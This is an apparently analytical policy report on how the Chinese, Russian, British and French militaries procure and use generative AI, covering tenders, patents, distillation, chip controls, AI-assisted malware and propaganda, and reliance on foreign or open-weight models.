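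Much of this work calls for detectors, which do things like pick out a ship in a satellite image or a submarine in sonar noise. Generative models can translate and summarise foreign reports for officers, or draft a set of options. In December 2025 the Pentagon told Congress that language models could help the PLA write code for cyber operations, answer decision-makers' questions and tailor content for influence campaigns, as DefenseScoop (2025) reported. Experts at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences also see generated media as a way to wear down an adversary's morale, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes*.

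The PLA also has its own reason to adopt AI decision support. Its leaders doubt their officers' judgement, and Probasco and colleagues think those leaders see the technology partly as a way to compensate. But an officer who judges badly without a model may be just as bad at noticing when the model is wrong.

### What the PLA has asked for

The CSET researchers collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found the documents with keywords and an OpenAI model, had the model translate them, then read a large subset themselves and checked it against the Chinese originals. One unit wanted several "large foundation models" to work together on video, images, speech, text and code. Another wanted a language model to gather online material about people the PLA might try to influence. The PLA also requested a "fake sample library", with source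 material in at least ten languages and software to swap faces in videos.

The figure of 9,000 covers more than generative AI projects. CSET counts a request as "AI-related" if the work may involve collecting, processing or labelling data, so the total includes many requests for cameras, drones and databases. The researchers did not count requests by technique because many lacked the necessary detail. Most requests had small budgets and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests prototyping. None was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the requests whether any supplier delivered something that worked.

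The study period ended just as the Chinese company DeepSeek released the models that made it famous, V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Both are open-weight, meaning that DeepSeek published the parameters and anyone can download the models and run them on their own computers. This suits an army, which can put a model on a network with no internet connection, where the developer has no access to it.

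PLA buyers began naming DeepSeek in early 2025. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, found more than 150 references to it in military and defence-industry procurement records between February and late May 2025, though some were repeat references to the same document. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, covered six months of notices on the PLA's procurement platform and found dozens that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. These are a tiny share of the total, since the platform carries around 25,000 notices a day.

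Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records for an October 2025 investigation, which the Taipei Times carried. It saw a dozen tenders from that year that indicated use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's model family.

These counts can't be added together because the studies overlap. Reuters used a prepublication copy of Jamestown's study but couldn't verify all the tenders in it. CSET and Recorded Future both describe a request for a language model that would scan the internet for "early signs and related signals" of infectious disease, almost certainly the same tender. Their findings are also hard for other researchers to check. CSET left out citations because the documents were sensitive and had disappeared from the web, and Recorded Future doesn't share its procurement records. The studies' agreement is still evidence, but weaker evidence than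 four independent findings would be.

Haver applied the strictest test, counting a reference only if something else in the record confirmed that the model was generative. This was because Chinese buyers often write "large model", which also covers models that generate nothing. Out of hundreds of likely references, the test left three likely cases of the military or its suppliers buying, or trying to buy, generative AI for intelligence work, plus fifteen plausible ones. One of the three was the disease monitor. In another, an unnamed military or industry buyer wanted a large model to process foreign websites and social media and write reports. In the third, a research institute of the state shipbuilding corporation wanted document-processing tools that worked with an OpenAI interface.

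More recent requests are for more directly military work. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) previews a separate CSET study of the PLA's purchases of language models. In one example, from August 2025, a unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, extract key information, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. In another, the buyer wanted DeepSeek in a command system for a group of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range, a closed network for practising attack and defence, that would connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

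The newest batch of notices comes from the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), a joint investigation with the House Homeland Security Committee. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) lists several of them. In October 2024 a military buyer wanted GLM, a model family from the Beijing company Zhipu, on an office network. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would use both Qwen and DeepSeek. A request for comments issued in May named DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax's models. All four had to run on an internal network without internet access, and the buyer planned to use them to write software and build AI agents.

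One notice from this batch, dated 10 July, is for a cyber range with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Both phrases also appear in the Anhui request. One project may have gone through several notices, or two units may have copied a template. Either way, the number of notices can rise without an equal rise in projects.

### A patent for an intelligence model

The fullest public description of what such a system might do is a patent from the Ordnance Science and Research Academy of China, which belongs to the large state-owned arms maker Norinco. The academy applied for the patent in October 2024 and received it in May 2025. Haver translated and summarised its main parts.

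The inventors start with ChatGLM, an open model from Zhipu and Tsinghua University, and collect five kinds of data: public sources, human informants, intercepted signals, maps and satellite images, and technical details of weapons. They then structure each kind to suit its content. For example, reports from informants become a map of who knows whom, and signals become a record of how traffic changes over time.

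The inventors build nine datasets from this, on subjects such as tactics and the intelligence that commanders need in combat, and use them to make two more. The first is a set of sample instructions and answers, which military specialists check and correct. The inventors use it to fine-tune the model (train it further on specialised material), adjusting only a small share of its parameters to keep the cost down. The second is a searchable store that takes in new intelligence in real time. Software adds relevant material from it to each question before the model answers, much like the document store that Mishra and Reiner list among the remedies for hallucination.

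An officer would use the finished system through a template with five parts: a role, an instruction, context, input data and the kind of output wanted. In one template, the user is a policymaker, military commander or security adviser. The instruction is to work out a response, the context includes strategic objectives and available resources, and the input includes intelligence reports and the output of early-warning systems. The model then writes an action plan or emergency measures. Other templates are for people who collect intelligence, clean data or look for hidden patterns in it.

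The inventors want the model to support every stage of intelligence work, from planning what to collect to evaluating the result. This is ambitious but also a weakness, because the same model could write a report, turn it into a plan and then help judge the report's accuracy. If it misread an intercepted message at the start, it might well misread it again when checking. The inventors also assume they can train on secret material, although researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences had listed the use of state secrets for training as an unsolved problem in November 2023.

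The patent is good evidence that a major arms maker has thought hard about the design, but on its own it counts only as debate.

### Private suppliers

The PLA has turned to civilian companies, under a policy Beijing calls military-civil fusion, because the state arms makers have struggled with this kind of technology. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, compiled 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards. Close to three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won the contracts were newer suppliers that reported no state ownership. Cheung and Lau found that private companies also won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools, possibly because they adapt faster than state firms.

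One of the biggest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that builds its machines around Huawei chips and is cleared for classified work. Other firms sell finished models. DataExa, based in Xiamen, describes its "Tianji" model as China's first military model and claims it has more than 70 uses, from combat command to coordinating drone swarms. DataExa seems to have built it from other developers' models, including ChatGLM and Meta's Llama.

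TRS, an older data company, is the more convincing case. Its annual report for 2024 lists the PLA's National Defense University and National University of Defense Technology among the customers for a model that analyses open-source intelligence. A listed company takes a real risk if it invents customers in an annual report, although any supplier has a strong incentive to exaggerate how well its product works.

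It is less clear how far the model developers cooperate with the PLA. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The tenders can't settle this, because a contractor can download DeepSeek's weights without the company's involvement. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States and told the House investigators that it had not paid or signed an agreement with any Chinese developer. A PLA contractor could do the same. There is some separate evidence about Zhipu. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had only "moderate confidence" that this showed a channel between the two, and did not say what the visitors discussed.

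Open weights also make a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon hard to imagine in China. A developer that has published its model can write conditions into the licence, but it has no practical way to enforce them on a military network it can't monitor.

### Backers and doubters

Most Chinese military researchers who write about DeepSeek support its adoption, at least in print, including some at the Chengdu Aircraft Design Research Institute and the National University of Defense Technology. Some of the university's researchers wrote that DeepSeek's design cuts the energy used in training by about 40 per cent compared with models like GPT-4, with no loss of accuracy. Others at the university wanted to use it in electronic warfare to combine radar, satellite and drone data so that commanders can respond faster to jamming. A senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute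 who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters said that his team was already using DeepSeek in research.

Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would have taken human planners 48 hours. Reuters couldn't verify this. The comparison is odd, since planners would have to assess a scenario about every 17 seconds to finish in 48 hours. The figures also measure only speed, not the quality of the assessments.

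Experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy judged DeepSeek's R1 too large for small drones in the field. They considered V3 more compact but weaker at reasoning, and warned that it sometimes gave unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and the full versions are the same size, so the experts may have meant a smaller derivative. Defence institutes that tested DeepSeek models also reported fluctuating response times, results that were hard to reproduce on a strained network, and samples too small to support firm conclusions.

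Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences had similar worries before DeepSeek's rise. In February 2024 some warned that the limits of ChatGPT-like models in command systems could have catastrophic consequences. That June, researchers from the academy and two civilian universities wrote that existing models hallucinated too much for direct use in open-source intelligence. The same team then presented its own Llama-based model and claimed it could support analysis, planning and command decisions.

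This combination is typical. Few Chinese military researchers say the PLA should avoid language models. Most of the sceptics want specialised models, more testing and human checks, and even DeepSeek's supporters tend to add that the PLA must verify its advantages for itself. These views come from individuals and institutes writing in journals and are not necessarily policy, as Haver also notes.

Political bias in the models is a further problem, which China's analysts can discuss only in part. In 2024 researchers at the People's Public Security University warned that ChatGPT could bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work. Haver worries about bias towards the party's views. Chinese intelligence officers already face pressure to conform to those views, and a model trained on their past reports, by developers keen to appear politically safe, would probably repeat the same biases.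 More testing won't fix this if the testers share those biases. The model might reinforce a tendency to assume the worst of foreign governments, and a commander could mistake its agreement for independent confirmation.

### Chips and borrowed knowledge

In September 2022 the United States banned exports to China of the A100 and H100, Nvidia's most sought-after AI chips at the time. PLA institutions kept asking for them. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware made between 2023 and 2026. In one, from May 2025, a PLA laboratory requested sixteen H100s for research with two models, "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B. The first is most likely a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek retrained. Reuters counted 35 patent applications over two years in which researchers at the National University of Defense Technology and seven other defence-linked universities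 mentioned the A100, compared with 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips.

Nvidia responds that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military, and that small quantities of old hardware enable nothing new. Nvidia has a commercial interest in making this argument, but patents also lag behind what the PLA uses now, because researchers describe the machines they had when they did the work. Some may have bought theirs before the ban.

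McFaul and Bresnick conclude that restricting chips would slow the PLA down, because it relies on commercial models, many of which were trained on American hardware. The argument is sound for future models but weaker for current ones, because the PLA can already download their weights, and running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at the National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that US restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".

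China's commercial developers have so far coped well with their shortage of computing power. Luong (2026) found in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, that Chinese laboratories were working close to the frontier despite the shortage. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) goes further on cyber operations, citing an American developer's finding from September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits by itself. The developer judged the model comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

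Chinese military researchers also get around the shortage with a technique called distillation. They put many questions to a strong "teacher" model, collect its answers and train a small "student" model to reproduce them. The student can run on modest hardware. In July 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on the subject and found that researchers with military ties widely use the technique (published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

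In one paper, members of PLA Unit 96941 said that outside models were unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of computer code, then trained a domestic model on them so that it could summarise code entirely inside military networks. Reuters describes the unit as an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, infers from the unit's number, which begins with 96, that it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles. Even if it does, summarising code is far removed from a nuclear role.

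Cheung also points out that Chinese journals take a year or two to publish, so these papers describe work with the models of 2023 and 2024 and probably understate what the PLA can do now. But a distilled model usually remains weaker than the model it was trained to imitate. In *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), Trevor Koverko, who co-founded an AI data company, describes distillation as "transferring selected capabilities", not as independence from the leading models.

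Combat data is harder to get. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so the PLA has few recent records of its own real operations on which to train a model. It can study other countries' wars, and one request in CSET's collection was for rapid machine translation of Ukrainian documents. It can also use exercises and simulations, as the Academy of Military Sciences did when it tested a distilled target-recognition model with simulated drones, ships and unmanned submarines. But a model that does well in a simulation may have learned only the assumptions of the simulation's designers.

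### How far adoption has gone

Reuters could not establish whether companies had built all the products in the documents it reviewed, or whether anyone had fulfilled a November 2024 tender for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives. It also could not confirm Cheung's finding that the PLA was making more use of contractors who claim to rely only on Chinese hardware. In February 2025, Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that runs on DeepSeek and can carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour, but the launch does not show that soldiers have the vehicle.

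Even so, China is well past debate. TRS's named customers, the contract awards and the reported tests of DeepSeek models make it very likely that parts of the PLA have run generative models, which would put China at the trial level. It would be strange if so many short, cheap contracts had produced no working system. The evidence for general access is weaker. The notices for GLM on an office network and for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records show that the PLA wants models for everyday work, but not how many people can use them.

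There is no public proof that the PLA has used generative AI in operations. The House committees, which had classified briefings and good reason to publicise such a case, did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The closest evidence comes from Probasco and colleagues, who cite reports that Beijing uses generative AI in its influence campaigns against Taiwan. This would be operational use if a PLA unit were responsible, but they don't attribute the work to one. The January 2026 request for a command system with Qwen and DeepSeek shows that the PLA intends to integrate generative AI into its systems. The procurement studies cover only what the PLA chose to publish, and its classified projects may be further along.

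## Russia: what is known of its military use of generative AI

Russia's defence ministry runs a large language model on its own network, and more than 2,000 people in the armed forces' central offices can use it. Dmitry Shcherbinin, the deputy minister responsible for digital technology, gave the figure to a Russian business daily in November 2026, in an interview summarised in Kommersant's *Доступ к языковой модели Минобороны получили более 2 тыс. человек* (2026). China's PLA has released no comparable figure.

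Outsiders had little evidence before this. Bendett, who studies Russian military technology at the US research organisation CNA, wrote in *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* that it was often difficult to tell whether the ministry had used AI-enabled systems at all, even in Ukraine. Reporting on the war provides little information about generative AI either, because most of it concerns drones that recognise targets.

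### A model for headquarters paperwork

The ministry first tried its model on an open network, then moved it to a confidential one, where staff can work with documents marked "for official use", a Russian grade of restriction below secret. Developers have linked the model to Garant and Konsultant, two databases of Russian law, and staff use it to search legislation, summarise what they find and draft short briefs. The ministry is also building a store of its own documents for the model to search before it answers, and will next add the minister's orders and military manuals.

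This is a sensible place to start, because an officer can check an answer about the law against the text of the law, but the ministry has not published an error rate.

A second system uses AI agents to build tables and condense long documents. Shcherbinin said that more than 1,400 people had used it the previous day, according to *Щербинин* (2026), a report by Zvezda, the ministry's own television channel. Khomyakov (2026), in *Russia’s Defense Ministry Expands AI and SVOD Adoption*, gives 1,400 as the total number of users, probably a misreading of the same statement. Khomyakov also mentions agents that draft regulations and make presentations. A daily count is more informative than the Pentagon's running totals, although Shcherbinin chose which day to report.

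These numbers are far smaller than the Pentagon's 1.7 million users. The 2,000 people work in more than 35 bodies, an average of fewer than 60 in each. Russia's armed forces have an authorised strength of 1.5 million, so for the forces as a whole this is a trial. The ministry plainly intends to keep and expand the service, so its central staff may be at the start of general access, but it hasn't said how many people work in its central offices.

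Neither Kommersant nor Zvezda names the underlying model. In November 2025 President Vladimir Putin insisted that defence rely exclusively on domestic AI (Bondar 2026, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*). This would point to GigaChat, from the state-owned bank Sberbank, or YandexGPT, from the technology company Yandex. But the same study, for the Washington think tank CSIS, found that Russian developers build military applications on foreign open-weight models, including those of Meta (Llama) and France's Mistral, as well as Qwen and DeepSeek. Bondar's earlier CSIS study, *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, found no public evidence of formal partnerships between the ministry and Russia's big technology companies.

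The absence of a contract will now be even weaker evidence that the ministry is not using generative AI. In late November 2026 Sberbank released GigaChat 4, a model with 708 billion parameters, under a licence that lets anyone download and use it (Antipov, 2026, *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*). The ministry could run it without signing a contract, just as a PLA contractor can run DeepSeek.

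### The ministry's plans

Andrei Belousov, the defence minister, told the ministry's year-end meeting in December 2025 that AI needed particular attention because it would improve decisions by "commanders and officers at all levels" (TASS, *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention*, 2025). Shcherbinin has since described a ten-year plan for digital technology, with most of the work planned for the near future. He divides military AI into command of troops, control of weapons and everyday work. The two systems with published user figures are both in the third category.

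Russian rules don't yet allow some AI tools into ordinary service. Kommersant's *В Минобороны рассказали о режиме военно-технических экспериментов* (2026) explains that the Defence Ministry can still use them under what it calls a military-technical experiment. The ministry can limit who uses a tool, put it on a separate part of the network and set technical and legal restrictions. After testing the tool and assessing the risks, it decides what further use would require. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board has a similar purpose but waives the requirements, whereas the Russian procedure, at least on paper, restricts a tool until the ministry has tested it.

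In October 2026 the Defence Ministry announced its own service for training military neural networks, promising better adaptability and strong encryption (RIA Novosti, *В Минобороны рассказали о значении сервиса для военных нейросетей*, 2026). "Neural networks" covers both detectors and language models, so the service may not involve generative AI.

Putin has ordered a national AI headquarters to promote generative AI across industries and regions. *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, an article by the Ukrainian military analyst Sokolov, reports that the state armament programme for 2027–2036 provides for AI in command systems, air defence and strategic nuclear forces, among other areas. The programme is classified, so it isn't clear whether this includes generative AI.

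### AI at the front

Russia's most advanced military AI is in its drones. Bondar judges that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian engineers who examined captured V2Us found a computer powerful enough to pick targets on board, but no equipment for an operator to control them. A V2U would not need a generative model to pick targets or operate autonomously.

The same is true of Glaz/Groza, a widely used set of programs that turns a drone operator's click on a target into coordinates, then uses firing tables to calculate firing instructions for artillery. Svod, a newer family of digital services, gives soldiers a shared picture of the battlefield, and by September 2026 all six of Russia's force groupings were using some part of it. Shcherbinin stressed to Sotak (2026), in *«ИИ уже стал фактором военного превосходства»*, that Svod does not automate command.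 Soldiers can report faults in it through chatbots, but these may just follow a script.

Software that Russia is now testing in combat is harder to classify. It merges satellite, sensor and open-source data into a constantly updated model of the battlefield, identifies objects and works out how they are connected. Kommersant's *В Минобороны рассказали о боевой апробации ИИ-систем* (2026) reports that it can recommend targets and then the best weapon for each, based on speed, range, accuracy and cost. Shcherbinin compared this kind of technology to the products of Palantir and the American arms company Anduril.

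The comparison with Palantir's Maven leaves open the possibility that the Russian system uses a language model, because Maven contained language models during the war with Iran. But conventional software can match weapons to targets, and the description also fits a set of detectors and an optimisation program. No public evidence yet establishes that a language model is used to process the open sources. If one is, Russia would be at the fourth level, operational use, in targeting.

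Platform-GNS is a Russian toolkit for building image-recognition software, free to defence firms and ministry organisations. According to CSIS, its developers planned to add support for language models in 2025–2026. That would make it easier to put a language model into the same products as a target detector, but this report counts a planned feature only as debate.

### Hacking and propaganda

The firmest evidence of operational use concerns APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. According to KCSI, the group used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder model. The case became public in July 2025, when Ukraine's government computer-emergency team described malware called LameHug. The malware sent written requests to the model over the internet and ran the commands it returned, which gathered information about the infected computer and copied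 documents from it.

The Ukrainian team attributed the attack to APT28 with moderate confidence. If the attribution is right, part of the Russian armed forces has used a Chinese generative model against real targets. The model ran on an outside service that could have cut off access, so the attack looks more like a field experiment than the use of a mature weapon.

Other claims about cyber operations are vaguer. Russia.Post, an online journal, cites the British minister Pat McFadden as saying that Russia is trying to use AI to strengthen attacks on British infrastructure. It also describes personalised messages that trick Ukrainian soldiers into clicking on malicious links. Both a person and an LLM can write such messages in good Ukrainian, and the message alone rarely shows which of them did.

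There is plenty of AI-generated Russian propaganda, but little proof that the military made it. *Can AI help Russia Decisively Improve its Information War Against the West?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes fake articles that imitate Western news outlets, deepfake audio and video, and automated accounts that pose as ordinary supporters of a cause. T2COM (2025), a US Army command, attributes the use of language models and deepfakes abroad to "Russian networks". Such networks can include contractors and volunteers as well as officers, so their output does not establish how advanced the armed forces' own use of generative AI is.

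*Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026), a study by the Washington research group ISW, found that some Russian units and military bloggers had used AI to alter videos of flag-raisings in places that Russian forces had not taken. ISW considers this a grassroots effort. The units' use of AI counts as operational, but it doesn't show that the defence ministry has adopted generative AI. The false videos could even hurt Russian commanders, who need to know which villages their troops hold.

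### What Russian specialists want, and what worries them

Russian military writers most want AI to help with documents. According to an analysis that CSIS cites, commanders spend more than 55 per cent of their time in planning and running an operation on drafting, presenting and getting approval for paperwork. The writers would also like AI to forecast how far and how fast an advance will go and what losses to expect, then suggest courses of action, with the commander still making the decision.

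In Russian assessments, image recognition and similar work scored 6 to 9 on the nine-step technology readiness scale, meaning that it had at least worked in realistic tests. Text processing scored 1 to 3, which indicates early research. Specialists doubted that existing models could capture meaning, context and intent in Russian military texts, and the armed forces had no certified text tools.

Those assessments came before Shcherbinin's interview, and the ministry's system now does some of what they described as immature. This is probably partly because the field moved quickly, but the tasks also differ. Finding the right paragraph in a statute is much easier than working out what a battalion commander's report leaves unsaid, and the ministry has announced only work of the easier kind.

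Secrecy is the other big worry. Igor Ashmanov, a Russian software entrepreneur who campaigns for state control of the internet, told Putin's human rights council in December 2025 that officials were using Western language models for daily tasks because the models were better. He warned that state secrets would leak. Such informal use gives the ministry a good reason to offer its own model, though it doesn't count as official adoption.

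Convenient software has already put Russian soldiers at risk. Many relied on AlpineQuest, a map app for hikers, until early 2025, when someone circulated a version with spyware that sent out their locations and files. Shcherbinin, who is concerned about AI-driven cyberattacks, said that groups of AI agents could find as many weaknesses in a computer system in minutes as a skilled hacker would find in a month, and that Russia's adversary was already using such systems.

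Some of the distrust is ideological. In March 2026, a Russian proposal to restrict ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude cited "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and "Traditional Values" are Part of the Same Security* (2026) traces the idea to military writing that has treated values and national identity as a battlefield since at least 2014. On this view, a foreign model's answers are a security risk even if the model never leaks a document.

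### Chips, people and foreign models

Russia is three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI, according to a state-linked centre at Moscow's Higher School of Economics that Sokolov cites. The estimate is somewhat more credible because Russian officials usually have reason to flatter their own industry. In 2026, Putin claimed that Russia was one of three countries able to build their own models for sensitive uses such as defence, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. Both claims could be true, since Russia's models could still be worse than American and Chinese ones.

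Hardware is a large part of the problem. Russia's national AI strategy aims to raise computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop by 2030 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). Russian factories hope to be able to make 28-nanometre chips, a technology from 2011, by the same year. Meanwhile, Russia imports what it can. The Delta Sprut XL, which its maker advertised in December 2025 as Russia's most powerful AI platform, holds up to 20 Nvidia H200 chips, which sanctions bar from Russia. Sberbank's head discussed buying Chinese chips for GigaChat during Putin's visit to China in May 2026.

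The shortage matters much less for the uses Russia has disclosed. GigaChat 4 needs roughly 1.4 terabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, and a fully equipped Sprut, with 20 H200s, has about 2.8 terabytes, so a single machine could hold the model. A few such machines might well serve 2,000 people who search laws and write briefs. Sanctions are a greater obstacle to training new models or giving the entire force access to one. T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025) argues that Russia favours military AI that needs less computing power, which fits the emphasis on drones.

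Skilled people are also scarce. Many technology specialists left Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The government wants universities to produce 15,500 AI graduates a year by 2030, up from 3,048 in 2022. The army has begun developing AI skills before university. At its first AI festival, in November 2025, military-school cadets showed a program that searches Telegram channels for "terrorist threats".

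Foreign open-weight models make up for some of this. On Yandex's platform for business customers, the company's own models handled only 54 per cent of the text in the first half of 2026, while Qwen handled 21.2 per cent and DeepSeek 13.5 per cent, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). These customers are civilian, but CSIS expects the military to draw on the same tools and engineers. If the military ran its own copy of Qwen, it would still depend on Alibaba for new versions, and its own testers would have to find any unwanted behaviour in the current one.

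## Britain and France: allied suppliers and national control

Neither Britain nor France can match what American companies spend on language models, so each has to decide whose models its forces will depend on. Saltini wrote in 2023 that France wanted a degree of strategic autonomy in AI, whereas Britain, like China, Russia and the United States, wanted technological superiority. A ministry that wants the best model will probably buy an American one, while one that cares most about control may accept a weaker model that it can run in its own country.

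Long before generative AI, Britain and France decided how far to rely on allies for their nuclear weapons. Britain builds its own warheads but puts them on American Trident missiles, from a stock it shares with the US Navy. France builds both its warheads and its missiles. In AI, Britain's best-known laboratory, DeepMind, has belonged to Google since 2014, while France has Mistral AI, a Paris company that develops its own models.

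### What a supplier can do

If a British headquarters sends questions over the internet to a model on an American developer's servers, the developer can change the model overnight, refuse some requests or close the account. It also receives every document staff paste in. The contract may forbid the developer to read or keep these documents, but an American court can still order it to hand over data it controls, even when the servers are outside the United States.

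The developer has much less power if the ministry runs the model on the ministry's own machines. The developer cannot see the ministry's questions or switch the model off, as the California court found with Claude. But the ministry still depends on the developer for newer versions, and its licence may expire. With an open-weight model, the ministry can keep its copy, but it must adapt the model itself or pay another company to do so, and the developer may decide not to publish the next version.

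Terms of use apply wherever the model runs, so a licence can forbid a use that the model would carry out on the ministry's own server. A dispute over terms can end in a break with the supplier, as the Pentagon's did with Anthropic over two such limits. A British or French minister would also have less leverage than Hegseth, who could threaten to use the Defense Production Act.

The US government can also restrict what American companies sell abroad, so an ally could lose access because of a quarrel over trade or territory that had nothing to do with AI. No promise from the supplier protects against this, since the supplier would have to obey the government. People judge this risk differently depending on their view of the alliance, and that explains much of the disagreement about national control.

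### Britain's plans

The UK Government's *Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025), published in June, set out a ten-year programme for the British forces. Three outsiders wrote it: George Robertson, a former NATO secretary general; Richard Barrons, a retired general; and Fiona Hill, a foreign policy specialist. They called greater use of AI and autonomy in the conventional forces "an immediate priority" and argued that, as in Ukraine, it would make the forces more accurate and more lethal at a lower cost. Ministers accepted all 62 of their recommendations.

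The British government promised more than £1 billion to integrate its armed forces through a "digital targeting web", due in 2027. The web would connect sensors with decision-makers and with whatever weapon suits the target. A ship or a satellite might find the target, and an F-35, a drone or a cyber operation might disable it. The web will need at least partial access to a defence-wide cloud for secret data, and the reviewers wanted a minimum version ready in 2026.

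They also asked for a protected Defence AI Investment Fund and a group of "Digital Warfighters", specialists who would deploy alongside front-line troops, much as US Transportation Command put data scientists in its operations centre. They wanted the ministry to automate at least 20 per cent of its personnel, finance and commercial work by July 2028 as a first step.

None of these projects requires generative AI. The targeting web could run on detectors, maps and fast connections alone. The review is therefore good evidence that Britain wants AI throughout its forces, but much weaker evidence of how widely it wants to use language models.

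Slow procurement is a bigger obstacle to adopting language models than any lack of ambition. The reviewers found that the ministry took an average of 6.5 years to award contracts for projects worth more than £20 million. At that pace, a project contracted in June 2025 would have started at the end of 2018, almost four years before ChatGPT was released. The reviewers wanted contracts for commercial technology awarded within three months and at least 10 per cent of the equipment budget spent on novel technologies each year.

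Ministers had promised the Defence Investment Plan, which was meant to pay for all this, for autumn 2025 but published it on 2 July 2026. It includes £100 million for rapid AI delivery, money for the ministry's Defence AI Centre and a new group of expert advisers, according to ThreatCluster's *UK MOD Launches Defence Investment Plan Focusing on AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), a summary on a news-aggregation site.

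### British tools and American suppliers

It is hard to tell how much British defence staff use generative AI, and the Ministry of Defence may not know either. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports, based on a freedom-of-information request, that the ministry keeps no central record of AI use in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the software produces.

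Leaving the checking to staff is reasonable, since the person who asked for a summary is usually best placed to compare it with the source. The missing record is a bigger problem. If the ministry discovered that a model's summaries had been getting the terms of a treaty wrong, for example, it would have no list of the papers to correct. Those errors could also spread, because officials copy figures and phrases from one policy paper into the next, which doesn't happen with a travel form.

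The Royal Navy, 16 Air Assault Brigade and the UK Commando Force use Cobalt, a platform for coordinating missions from the British company Arondite, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2 December 2026). The government did not say which AI models Cobalt uses or whether any are generative. It described Arondite's work with the Commando Force and the brigade as "operational", but officials often use that word for work with front-line units, whether or not those units are on an operation.

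American companies supply much of the underlying technology. In September 2025 the ministry announced a £400 million cloud contract with Google and a partnership with Palantir on AI for military planning and targeting. Neither deal proves that British officers use a language model, because a cloud only hosts software and much of Palantir's software combines data. But both make it easier to add one later. Once the ministry's data are in an American company's system, a model that already works in that system has an advantage over others.

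Britain's clearest response to this problem is Sovereign Harness, a project in the December announcement. Arondite won £3.1 million to extend Cobalt so that the forces can swap AI models from many suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. The project probably includes generative models, because "harness" is a common term for the software that connects a language model to its tools and makes it an agent.

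Software of this kind puts a common layer between the user and the model. The layer translates an officer's request into the format that the current model expects, then translates the answer back. To change supplier, engineers only have to write a new translator. The layer handles differences in format better than differences in behaviour. A prompt that gets a careful answer from one model may get a careless one from another, so the forces would still have to repeat their tests after every swap.

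The second winner, Doubleword, received £2 million to give the British government access to open-weight models on infrastructure in the UK for 18 months. The company hopes to halve the cost of each unit of output. The contract covers government generally and states no defence use, but it addresses a weakness in the Arondite project. If every model on the list is American, being able to swap models protects the ministry from a dispute with one company but not from a decision by the US government. An open-weight model already running in Britain protects it from both.

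Both contracts come from a £180 million programme to make the government an early customer of British AI firms. Its purpose is partly economic, and the firms keep the intellectual property they create. The sums so far are small, with Arondite's contract worth less than 1 per cent of Google's.

Ministers now say the Arondite project will increase "strategic autonomy", the aim that Saltini attributed to France in 2023. They have good reasons for not going as far as France. Britain has built its defence policy around NATO and expects to fight any major power alongside allies, above all the United States, so tools that work with American ones are very useful. American models are also better. A ministry that insisted on a British model would get worse answers every day to guard against losing access to American models, which might never happen.

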